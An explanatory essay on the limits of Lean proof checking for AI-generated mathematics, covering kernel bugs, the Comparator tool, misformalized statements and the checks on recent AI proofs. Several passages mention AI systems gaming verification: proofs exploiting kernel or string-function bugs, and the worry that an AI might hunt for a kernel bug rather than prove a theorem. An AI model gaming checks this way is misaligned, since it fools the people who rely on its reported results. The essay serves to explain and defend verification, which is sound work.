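# What a Proof Checker Cannot Certify About AI-Produced Mathematics

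## What a proof checker checks

A proof assistant is software in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. In ordinary mathematical writing, the author leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and referees look for gaps. A formal proof includes every step, down to the rules of logic and a short list of axioms, which takes far more steps than anyone could follow by hand.

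The idea is several decades old, and there are many proof checkers, including Isabelle, Mizar, Metamath and Rocq (until recently Coq). Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems for Lean. Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean over other proof checkers.

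Formalization, the translation of a statement or proof into a proof assistant's language, used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to some 500,000 lines. AI systems changed this in 2026. In September Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that its system had produced in 11 days. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The phrase "the proof is checked in Lean" now accompanies much mathematics that perhaps no person has read in full. Its guarantee is exact but narrower than the phrase suggests.

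### Statements, proofs and the kernel

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The word `theorem` opens the declaration, and `four` is a name for later reference. The text between the colon and the sign `:=` is the formal statement, and everything after that sign is the proof. Here the proof is a single instruction, `decide`, which makes Lean settle the equation by calculation. Such instructions are called tactics. A tactic is a small program that builds a proof term, an expression in which every logical step is explicit. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* give the term for this theorem as `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`. Readers new to Lean don't need to follow the term, only to know that it is a definite object that another program can inspect.

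Lean's kernel is the small core program that alone decides whether a proof is accepted. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type, in the sense that "whole number" is a type of object, and treats a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a word. However complicated or unreliable tactics, editors and AI models are, the kernel checks what they produce without relying on them. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

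A formal statement can exist without any proof. Mathlib contained a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the famous conjecture about the zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers, while the problem was still open. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a proof that the author has not yet supplied:

```
theorem five : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
#print axioms five
```

Lean compiles the theorem with only a warning. The command on the last line prints the axioms (statements the kernel accepts without proof) that `five` depends on. The output includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, and `sorryAx` can be used to prove any statement.

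Three axioms belong to Lean's ordinary logic. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty. `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped into classes, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Any other axiom in the list is an assumption that somebody added.

### What the verdict depends on

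The kernel takes a formal statement *P*, a proof term *t*, and an environment *E*, which contains the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the kernel has already admitted. It computes whether *t* is a proof of *P* in *E*, which logicians write as *E* ⊢ *t* : *P*. If the kernel accepts *t* and works as intended, then *P* follows from the axioms and definitions in *E*. This property, called validity, is all that acceptance certifies. If the kernel rejects *t*, some other term may still prove *P*.

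Validity is relative to the axioms, so their strength matters. Most mathematicians, if pressed, name ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their foundation. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC stays consistent when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that this extended set theory and Lean also prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts the slightly enlarged set theory therefore has no special reason to worry about Lean's axioms.

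The verdict depends only on *E*, *P* and *t*, so two submissions that agree in all three get the same verdict. Suppose a graduate student writes a Lean proof in March and leaves it in a public folder. In June a company's AI model finds the file and reproduces it exactly, on top of the same version of Mathlib, and the company announces a discovery. The kernel has to accept both submissions or reject both. Yet the proof was new in March but not in June, and only the student's file names the right author. Rechecking cannot reveal these differences, because the checker receives the same input each time.

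The argument applies to anything that can differ between two such submissions, including the date, the author, the sources, the purpose, and the number of failed attempts before one succeeded. Novelty depends on the date, because a result or proof is novel only if it was absent from earlier mathematics. Attribution means correctly naming the people, works and systems behind a result, and it depends on the sources. Relevance is whether the proved statement answers the question that was asked. The kernel receives the statement *P* but not the question, which somebody put in ordinary language. Significance, or how much a result matters, can change over fifty years while *E*, *P* and *t* stay the same.

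A proof term *t* contains a great deal of information besides its correctness. Anyone can measure its length or list the library theorems it uses, and that list may give a good hint about where the ideas came from. People have to learn these things by studying *t*, because the checker's verdict is a single bit, the same for every proof that passes. Even a complete study of *t* will not reveal who wrote it or when.

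The kernel's verdict can support a conclusion about novelty when combined with other facts. If nobody had proved *P* before Friday, and the kernel accepts a proof of *P* on Friday, then the proof is new. This inference is valid, and the only risk is that its first premise is false. The evidence for that premise comes from people's knowledge of the literature, not from the kernel's check.

The certificate is worth having because it does not depend on who wrote the proof. A reader can accept a proof from a company with shares to sell, or from an AI model with a record of cheating on tests, because it goes through the same check as a proof by a Fields medallist. For the same reason, the certificate cannot be used to tell these authors apart.

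### Four questions about a Lean proof

In practice a reader sees a folder of code, an English sentence about what the code proves, and perhaps a screenshot of blue check marks beside a theorem, rather than *E*, *P* and *t* themselves. There are many ways for these to misrepresent what the kernel checked. The chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* in the official Lean Language Reference separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class as a precaution, without accusing any particular system of bad intent.

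In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed why the precaution is sensible. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks next to it. The kernel's logic was not at fault; the "proof" exploited a bug in a low-level function that extracts parts of text strings. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

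Buzzard proposes four questions to put to any Lean proof, above all one that an AI system wrote:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only a person who understands both the mathematics and the Lean definitions can settle question 1, and translation errors are common enough to need separate treatment. Software can settle the other three questions, some more easily than others.

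Compiling an AI-written proof can be a serious obstacle, since the code may be enormous and may in principle do anything to the machine that runs it, including deleting files. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to compile them in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any statement about the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

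Question 3 calls for two tests. The simpler one is to run the command `#print axioms`, which should list at most the three standard axioms. This catches a `sorry` in the supporting files, which the blue check marks miss because they appear beside a theorem even when an earlier result it uses has no complete proof. The command also reveals extra assumptions. Proofs that use compiled code to speed up a calculation need particular care, because the reader must then trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. In older versions of Lean, the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler` for such proofs, and The Lean Language Reference notes that external checkers cannot check them.

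However, `#print axioms` is part of Lean's user interface, and a hostile file can interfere with the program that runs it. A hostile library can also change the meaning of symbols in a theorem, so that the displayed statement looks like a famous conjecture while the underlying *P* is trivial. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that would compare a candidate proof with a reference version of the statement without relying on `#print axioms`.

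Lean now has a tool that does this, called Comparator, which takes two files. The reader, or somebody the reader trusts, writes the challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solution file comes from whoever says they have a proof. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, a settings file names the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox and exports the proof term as plain data. Then, outside the sandbox, where the solution's code can no longer interfere, it runs the kernel on the exported data and checks that the theorem proved there is the one in the challenge file.

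In the argument above, Comparator fixes *P* in advance and makes sure that the kernel receives the real *t*. According to the manual, the user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, Comparator's code, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the challenge statement. Question 4 is about the kernel.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, halving the number if it is even and otherwise tripling it and adding one, you will always reach 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of it, produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was bogus. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that has no proof in a sound system and from which every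 other statement follows.

In rough outline, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to the way Lean's kernel handles nested types. Lean users define new types by listing the ways to build their objects. A type is nested if its definition places it inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a node together with a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles a nested type by generating an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a "phantom" parameter, one that none of its building rules mention, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. An ill-formed expression there was enough to get a proof of `False` accepted. Ordinary Lean code could not do this, because the layer of Lean that reads such code catches the bad expression first. The attacker had to write a program that passed the definition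 directly to the kernel. De Moura's team had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that Lean's underlying theory was sound. He is right, but that gives limited comfort to a reader who relies on the program to check proofs. The attack needed an unusual route, but this does not excuse the mistake. De Moura rejects the suggestion of closing that route because the kernel must be able to refuse bad input from any source. An attacker could always write compiled files by hand.

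The release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug would also have got past Comparator when Comparator ran only the official kernel. A kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found days earlier, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was less of a threat to Comparator. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), that bug worked only if the hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator keeps the two apart.

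The usual answer to worries about the kernel is to run a second one. Because a proof term is plain data, anyone can write another program to check it, and a false proof must then get past both. The best known of these independent checkers is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. It did check the spot that the official kernel missed. Yet a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz file, because of an unrelated bug that its maintainers had only just fixed. The file put the kind of expression that the old nanoda let through into the spot that the official kernel didn't check.

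Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if people run current versions, since the false proof needed distinct bugs in two programs. I think another detail in the same post-mortem matters more. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for this part was ported from the official code. So assurance depends on how independently people wrote the kernels, much more than on how many kernels there are.

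In the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs. The rate of discovery rose in 2026. Daniel Selsam, an engineer at OpenAI, used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the September release note, lists three further soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. Some people began to wonder whether an AI system told to prove a hard theorem might quietly look for a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, considers this worry theoretical so far because he has seen no AI agent try it without being told to.

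Breitner's remedy was con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Anthropic's Claude models wrote it under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) explains that, according to the proof, every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory and so cannot contain a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind, but the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers.

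The consistency proof still rests on two assumptions. The first is that set theory is consistent. The proof has to assume this because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The second is that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly, even though the kernel's reliability is in question. This circularity is fairly harmless, because it would matter only if the consistency proof happened to exploit an undiscovered bug, and other kernels can recheck the proof.

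### The Riemann hypothesis

These precautions had their hardest test within weeks. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 files. There was no conventional paper for a referee to check, so confidence in the result rested on the machine check. Mathematicians are still writing explanations of the argument.

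The statement was already in Mathlib as a short definition named `RiemannHypothesis`. In ordinary language, it means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number, where zeros are easy to find, nor the exceptional point 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Alpöge's library proves this and four other theorems, including the analogous statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

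Andrew Sutherland of MIT began testing the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by 22:05 UTC:

| Test | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or unfinished code | No errors |
| List the axioms of the five theorems | `sorry` and added assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
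| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | 8,322 files identical, byte for byte |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel during the build | All accepted |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Bugs in the official kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Kernel bugs and flaws in Lean's logic | 1,468,418 declarations accepted in about 3 minutes |
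| Run lean4lean on the compiled files | Bugs in the official kernel | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Match the five theorems against a challenge file | A proof of some other statement | All five match |

The test on the Mathlib files concerns *E*. A sound kernel will accept a proof about a doctored zeta function, and comparing the files shows that nobody had doctored this one. Some runs gave no verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release declined the proof because they did not support one kind of type that occurs in it. A newer build of con-leche then accepted it. Comparator and the official kernel were still processing the exported data, which takes up more than 60 gigabytes.

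*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, completed by the following day at the University of Waterloo. It included a full compile, an axiom listing, a kernel replay and a nanoda run, all without errors. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their tests with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a weakness if readers had to rely on Claude's report of the results, but both published their logs. Sutherland also published the exported proof with digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check without any AI.

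On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. All six kernels that Rubinstein ran through Comparator accepted it, the same verdict the 17-million-line proof received.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of November 21, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), went through Buzzard's four questions in order and certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own. Several kernels written in different programming languages, including con-leche and con-ron, had accepted the export. For the question about the statement, the communities relied on experts in Lean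 and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's definition line by line, and cited no software.

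## Whether the proved statement is the one that was asked

Experts have read the statements of most machine-checked theorems less closely than that of the Riemann hypothesis. For those theorems, someone still has to check whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

When a formal proof does not answer the question that was asked, the usual cause is misformalization, in which the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one. But the mismatch can also arise before or after the translation into Lean. The mathematician's written statement may not capture the question they had in mind, and the announced result may not match what the Lean proof established. The kernel will accept a valid proof in all of these cases.

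### Two small misstatements

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. On Xena, his blog, Buzzard gives a Lean version with a mistake in it. With the letters changed, it comes to this:

```
theorem fermat : ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n := by sorry
```

The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, because *x* = *y* = *z* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still compiles the statement, as it did 2 + 2 = 5, but no proof of it will compile. An AI system that tries to prove it will waste time.

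A false statement can do more harm when the system may also try to prove its negation, as it may with many open problems. The negation of the statement above has a very short proof, which the kernel would accept as a "disproof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would be fooled in this case, but the same mistake in formalizing an obscure conjecture could produce a proof that passes for a real counterexample.

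Here is a misstatement that Lean can prove:

```
theorem reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

A Lean theorem can appear to say that some real number *x* has 1/*x* = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. The proof takes *x* = 0. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines anything divided by 0 to be 0. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* call such results "junk values" and give the logarithm of 0, which Mathlib also sets to 0, as another example. The convention does not make Lean inconsistent, because `/` names a function that differs from textbook division only when the divisor is 0.

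The second misstatement is far more dangerous than the first because a reader who did not know the convention would have no warning. Its proof contains no `sorry` and would pass Comparator and every independent kernel.

A statement can also become provable because its conditions contradict each other. The lecture notes take the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd and replace the condition "greater than 2" with "equal to 4". No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true. The contradiction is easy to see in a one-line statement, but much harder to see when two of a dozen technical conditions exclude each other.

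### Errors in translation

The best evidence on how often such mistakes happen comes from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains. It holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, sorted the 291 misformalizations that contributors had fixed by then:

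| Where the error arose | Type of error | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Lean parsed a symbol in an unexpected way | 9 |
| Translation | Lean's objects or operations behaved in an unexpected way | 103 |
| Translation | Wrong quantifier, wrong connective or missing condition | 140 |
| Incomplete source | The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| Faulty source | The statement changed as people repeated it | 15 |
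| Faulty source | The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

About 87% of these errors arose in translation. Some were tiny. Erdős problem 1054 asks whether the upper limit of a certain ratio is infinite, and a misplaced bracket made Lean take the upper limit of the sentence "the ratio is infinite" instead of the ratio. (The Erdős problems are the more than 1,200 questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.)

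Other errors came from Lean's conventions. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Lean counts those as 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Another definition was meant to capture groups of "polynomial growth", where the number of elements within *n* steps of the identity is at most *C*·*nᵈ* for some constants *C* and *d*. The definition also applied this bound at *n* = 0, where it equals 0 for any positive *d*. But the identity is always within 0 steps of itself, so the definition excluded the two-dimensional integer grid, a standard example of such a group.

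A formal statement can leave out a condition that specialists take for granted, as happened with Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The problem is whether, for any two sets *A* and *B* of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, some member of *A* plus some member of *B* must be composite. Specialists understand that *N* should be large, but the first Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upward. That version is false because when *N* = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

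The table counts only errors that somebody caught. A Lean expert can often spot a translation error without knowing the subject, but spotting an error in the source usually takes a specialist. So the table probably understates how often the source is wrong.

Firsching and colleagues also audited a fixed sample of 100 statements and found 14 that were unfaithful, which they treat as a minimum. Seven had drifted slightly but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had a trivial shortcut. Dangerous errors were therefore a small minority. But half the sample consisted of textbook exercises and simple supporting statements, so the figures may not carry over to research conjectures.

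### Badly stated questions

Even a perfect translation into Lean does not help if the original question was badly stated. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Formal Conjectures version of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean prover, which proved it.

The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, called bases, all at least 3. Subtracting 1 from each base and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of a given base at most once.

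The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power, as in 3⁰ = 1. If it does, the solution follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. If the available powers are listed in increasing order, starting with 1, and each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list, each used at most once.

The list passes this test. For any entry *x* and base *d*, let *dᵐ* be the first power of *d* that is at least *x*. The powers of *d* below *x* are 1, *d*, and so on up to *dᵐ⁻¹*, and their sum is (*dᵐ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since the numbers 1/(*d* − 1) total at least 1, summing this bound over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, which completes the proof.

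In 1996 Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li asked a harder question. Their version excludes 1 and all powers below any chosen exponent, and it requires that the bases share no common factor. When Erdős posed the problem elsewhere, he left out the condition on common factors and did not clearly exclude 1. Aristotle proved only the easier version. According to Firsching and colleagues, the Lean statement also contained an extra condition by mistake, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The kernel was right to accept the proof, and the statement was close to one that Erdős had published, but a reader who took "problem 124" to mean the 1996 question would still have been misled.

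In problem 918, whether the proved statement is the one that was asked depends on a single symbol. The infinite sizes begin with ℵ₀, the size of the set of whole numbers, followed by ℵ₁ and ℵ₂. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match. In 1968, Erdős and András Hajnal asked for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every part with ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. In a 1969 paper, Erdős dropped the words "at most".

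That makes the question trivial, because no such graph exists. If a part with ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number ℵ₀, it can be coloured with ℵ₀ colours. Some colour must cover ℵ₁ vertices, since a countable union of countable sets is countable. No two vertices of that colour are joined, so they form a part with ℵ₁ vertices and chromatic number 1, not ℵ₀. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, found a trivial solution of this sort while the Lean statement was still a draft, and commenters on Bloom's site found another for a looser reading of "part".

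A discovery like this can improve the original question. After several attempts to formalize problem 978, which concerns polynomial values not divisible by high powers of primes, the statement on Bloom's site gained several conditions missing from the original wording. The source for problem 728 omitted conditions that keep the problem from being trivial, and correcting this also affected what people could call new.

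### A weaker theorem beside a stronger claim

Last, a proved statement can be irrelevant even when the Lean code contains no mistake. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says that an internal AI model produced OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 6, 2026. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

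Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture in every dimension and characteristic. The conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra, had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. The kernel accepted a proof of only that corollary, but a reader who saw the paper, the folder of code and a successful check could easily conclude that it had accepted a proof of the full conjecture.

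Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said its Lean code covered every main theorem. His impression is that the company published while some formalizations were still incomplete. OpenAI therefore did not make a false claim about coverage, but readers still have to compare the code with the paper in each case.

Two figures are in circulation for how much of the release has Lean code. Buzzard gives about 45%, which would be some 325 of the 722 manuscripts, while the other figure is 290, or 40%. The most likely explanation is that one figure counts manuscripts and the other counts theorems. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems, so two manuscripts could easily share one piece of Lean code. Either way, after subtracting the 38 or so cases where the Lean code lacks the main theorem, 35% to 40% of the manuscripts have their main theorem in Lean. For many of these, nobody has yet finished the basic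 tests.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7, less than a day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

The withdrawals are very little statistical evidence that Lean-checked papers are more reliable. All three came from one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake placed at random would probably have landed among them anyway. The better reason to trust the Lean-checked papers on this point is that the kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign. That protection covers only what is in the code. Lean would miss a sign error in the part of paper 194 that goes beyond Corollary 5.4, just as it could not catch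 the error in the withdrawn papers.

Authors can avoid the problem by labelling their results carefully. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover of the same name, lists eight Formal Conjectures targets that the system proved. It notes that two graph theory conjectures, numbers 100 and 314 in a collection called Written on the Wall II, needed corrected statements first, and that each result concerns only the variant listed. With these notes, readers know to compare the corrected statements with the originals, which is especially worthwhile when a prover's own developers report the result.

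### How much there is to read

A Lean expert can check a formal version of a statement like Fermat's Last Theorem against the original in a minute. Other statements rest on long chains of definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means even though its own text stays the same.

Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, formally takes a long chain of definitions. Mathlib did not yet have some of them, such as the cycle class map, so a proposed statement for Formal Conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code on top of Mathlib when Buzzard wrote about it in November 2026. That code is needed only to state the conjecture, before anyone tries to prove it.

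The classification of finite simple groups is an even harder case. The theorem lists all the finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. Its statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, in a file that imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files.

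A reader can skip most of those lines, because imported theorems and their proofs do not affect what the statement means, and the kernel has checked them. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines matter, because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. That is still the length of a book, and he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

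Statements about whole numbers are much easier to formalize correctly. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many conjectures about integer sequences language models can prove, explains that these conjectures carry a relatively low risk of misformalization because they usually involve only integers and elementary operations on them. Reviewing several hundred of them could well take less effort than reviewing one statement like the Hodge conjecture.

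### How Google DeepMind reviewed its results

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on both kinds of problem. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, receives a Lean file with a theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should be. A language model proposes edits, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. Markers in the file show which parts the model may change, and a separate tool checks at the end that the theorem is unchanged. The system therefore could not make a problem easier by rewriting it, and any mistake in the statement had to be there from the start.

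For the Erdős problems, the team used all 353 Lean statements in Formal Conjectures as of early February 2026. The system proved nine of them. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. The team also published the proofs, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

Its table lists nine results, but problems 12 and 741 each appear twice because the system proved two parts of each. For problem 12, the answer to one of these parts implies the answer to the other, and a third part is still open. Two other entries are variants of the problems they are listed under. One of them, listed under problem 26, generalizes a question by Erdős but is not one that he asked. So "nine Erdős problems" means nine formal statements related to seven numbered problems. The paper labels all of this clearly, but the phrase "9 of 353" leaves it out.

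The review also found vague questions. Problem 125 concerns the density of the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The Lean version used natural density, which is the limit, as *N* grows, of the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to a set. That limit does not always exist. After the system found a proof using this reading, the question on Bloom's site was amended to ask about lower density, which always exists. In part (i) of problem 741, "density" was changed to "upper density" for a similar reason. The system then solved both amended versions, which makes these two results more convincing than they would have been without the corrections.

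The second set came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a large catalogue of number sequences and their properties. Google's Gemini model picked 500 of 2,649 conjectures and translated them into Lean. The team dropped eight because of a change of Lean version, leaving 492. Because no person had written these statements, the system had to prove "test lemmas" before attempting each conjecture, showing that the Lean definition produced the right first few terms of the sequence. These lemmas would catch a definition that started counting in the wrong place, but not a mistake in the conjecture about the sequence, such as a missing condition that *n* must be greater than 1. A manual review checked for such mistakes, and the reported total of 44 includes only proofs that passed it.

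Problem 57 on Green's list asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. For these, numerical experiments suggested a counterexample on a group with only three elements, and the system proved that it worked. The first proof was valid and its statement was a reasonable reading of the text, so only Green, not an internal review, could say that it answered the wrong question.

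### Is a proof evidence for its own statement?

Buzzard writes that, without a human check of the definitions in the classification of finite simple groups, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. More generally, most careless errors make a difficult statement false, and nobody can prove a false statement, so a successful proof suggests that there were no such errors.

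A successful proof is evidence against errors that make the formal statement false. But it is also evidence for errors that make the statement easier, because they increase the chance of a proof. How strongly a proof suggests that the statement is correct therefore depends on how likely the prover was to succeed with a correct one.

By a rough estimate, a new proof of an open conjecture has nearly an even chance of proving the wrong statement if nobody has rechecked the formalization. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a success rate of 9 in 353, or about 2.5 in 100. Suppose that two in every 100 statements contain a slip that allows a trivial proof, the upper figure from the Formal Conjectures audit, and that the prover always finds that proof. Then 100 statements yield about 4.5 proofs, two of them worthless. The audited sample contained no open conjectures, so the true figure could be quite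 different. But Firsching and colleagues report that when they inspect the proofs and disproofs that automated provers find across their collection, they mostly discover misformalizations.

The argument is much stronger for a theorem that mathematicians already know to be true, such as the classification. A correct statement of such a theorem certainly has a proof, and a capable system might well find it. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

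However, the proof would not reveal errors that make the list longer. If the theorem claims only that every finite simple group is on the list, it stays true when the list contains an extra group that does not belong there. In the extreme case, a careless definition of one family might include every group, which would make the theorem trivial. Separate proofs that each group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements would rule out most such errors.

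The length of a proof is a poor guide to whether its statement is trivial, because AI-written proofs can be hundreds of times longer than necessary, as the rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. Searching for a short proof is more informative. If a strong prover searches extensively and finds none, a trivial misstatement is less likely. It also helps to check whether the proof uses every condition in the theorem, since an unused condition may mean that part of the problem is missing from the statement.

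None of this would have helped with Green's problem 57. The version with real values was a theorem that needed a nontrivial proof, but it was not the one Green had in mind. A closely related theorem can be just as hard to prove as the intended one.

### Reviewed definitions and challenge files

A proof cannot fully establish that its statement is the intended one. The most effective way to make a statement more trustworthy is to build it from definitions that many others have already read and used, such as Mathlib's. People have reviewed those definitions, and thousands of theorems depend on them, so a wrong one would probably have caused problems somewhere. When a new statement is built from such definitions, a reader has to check only its last few lines.

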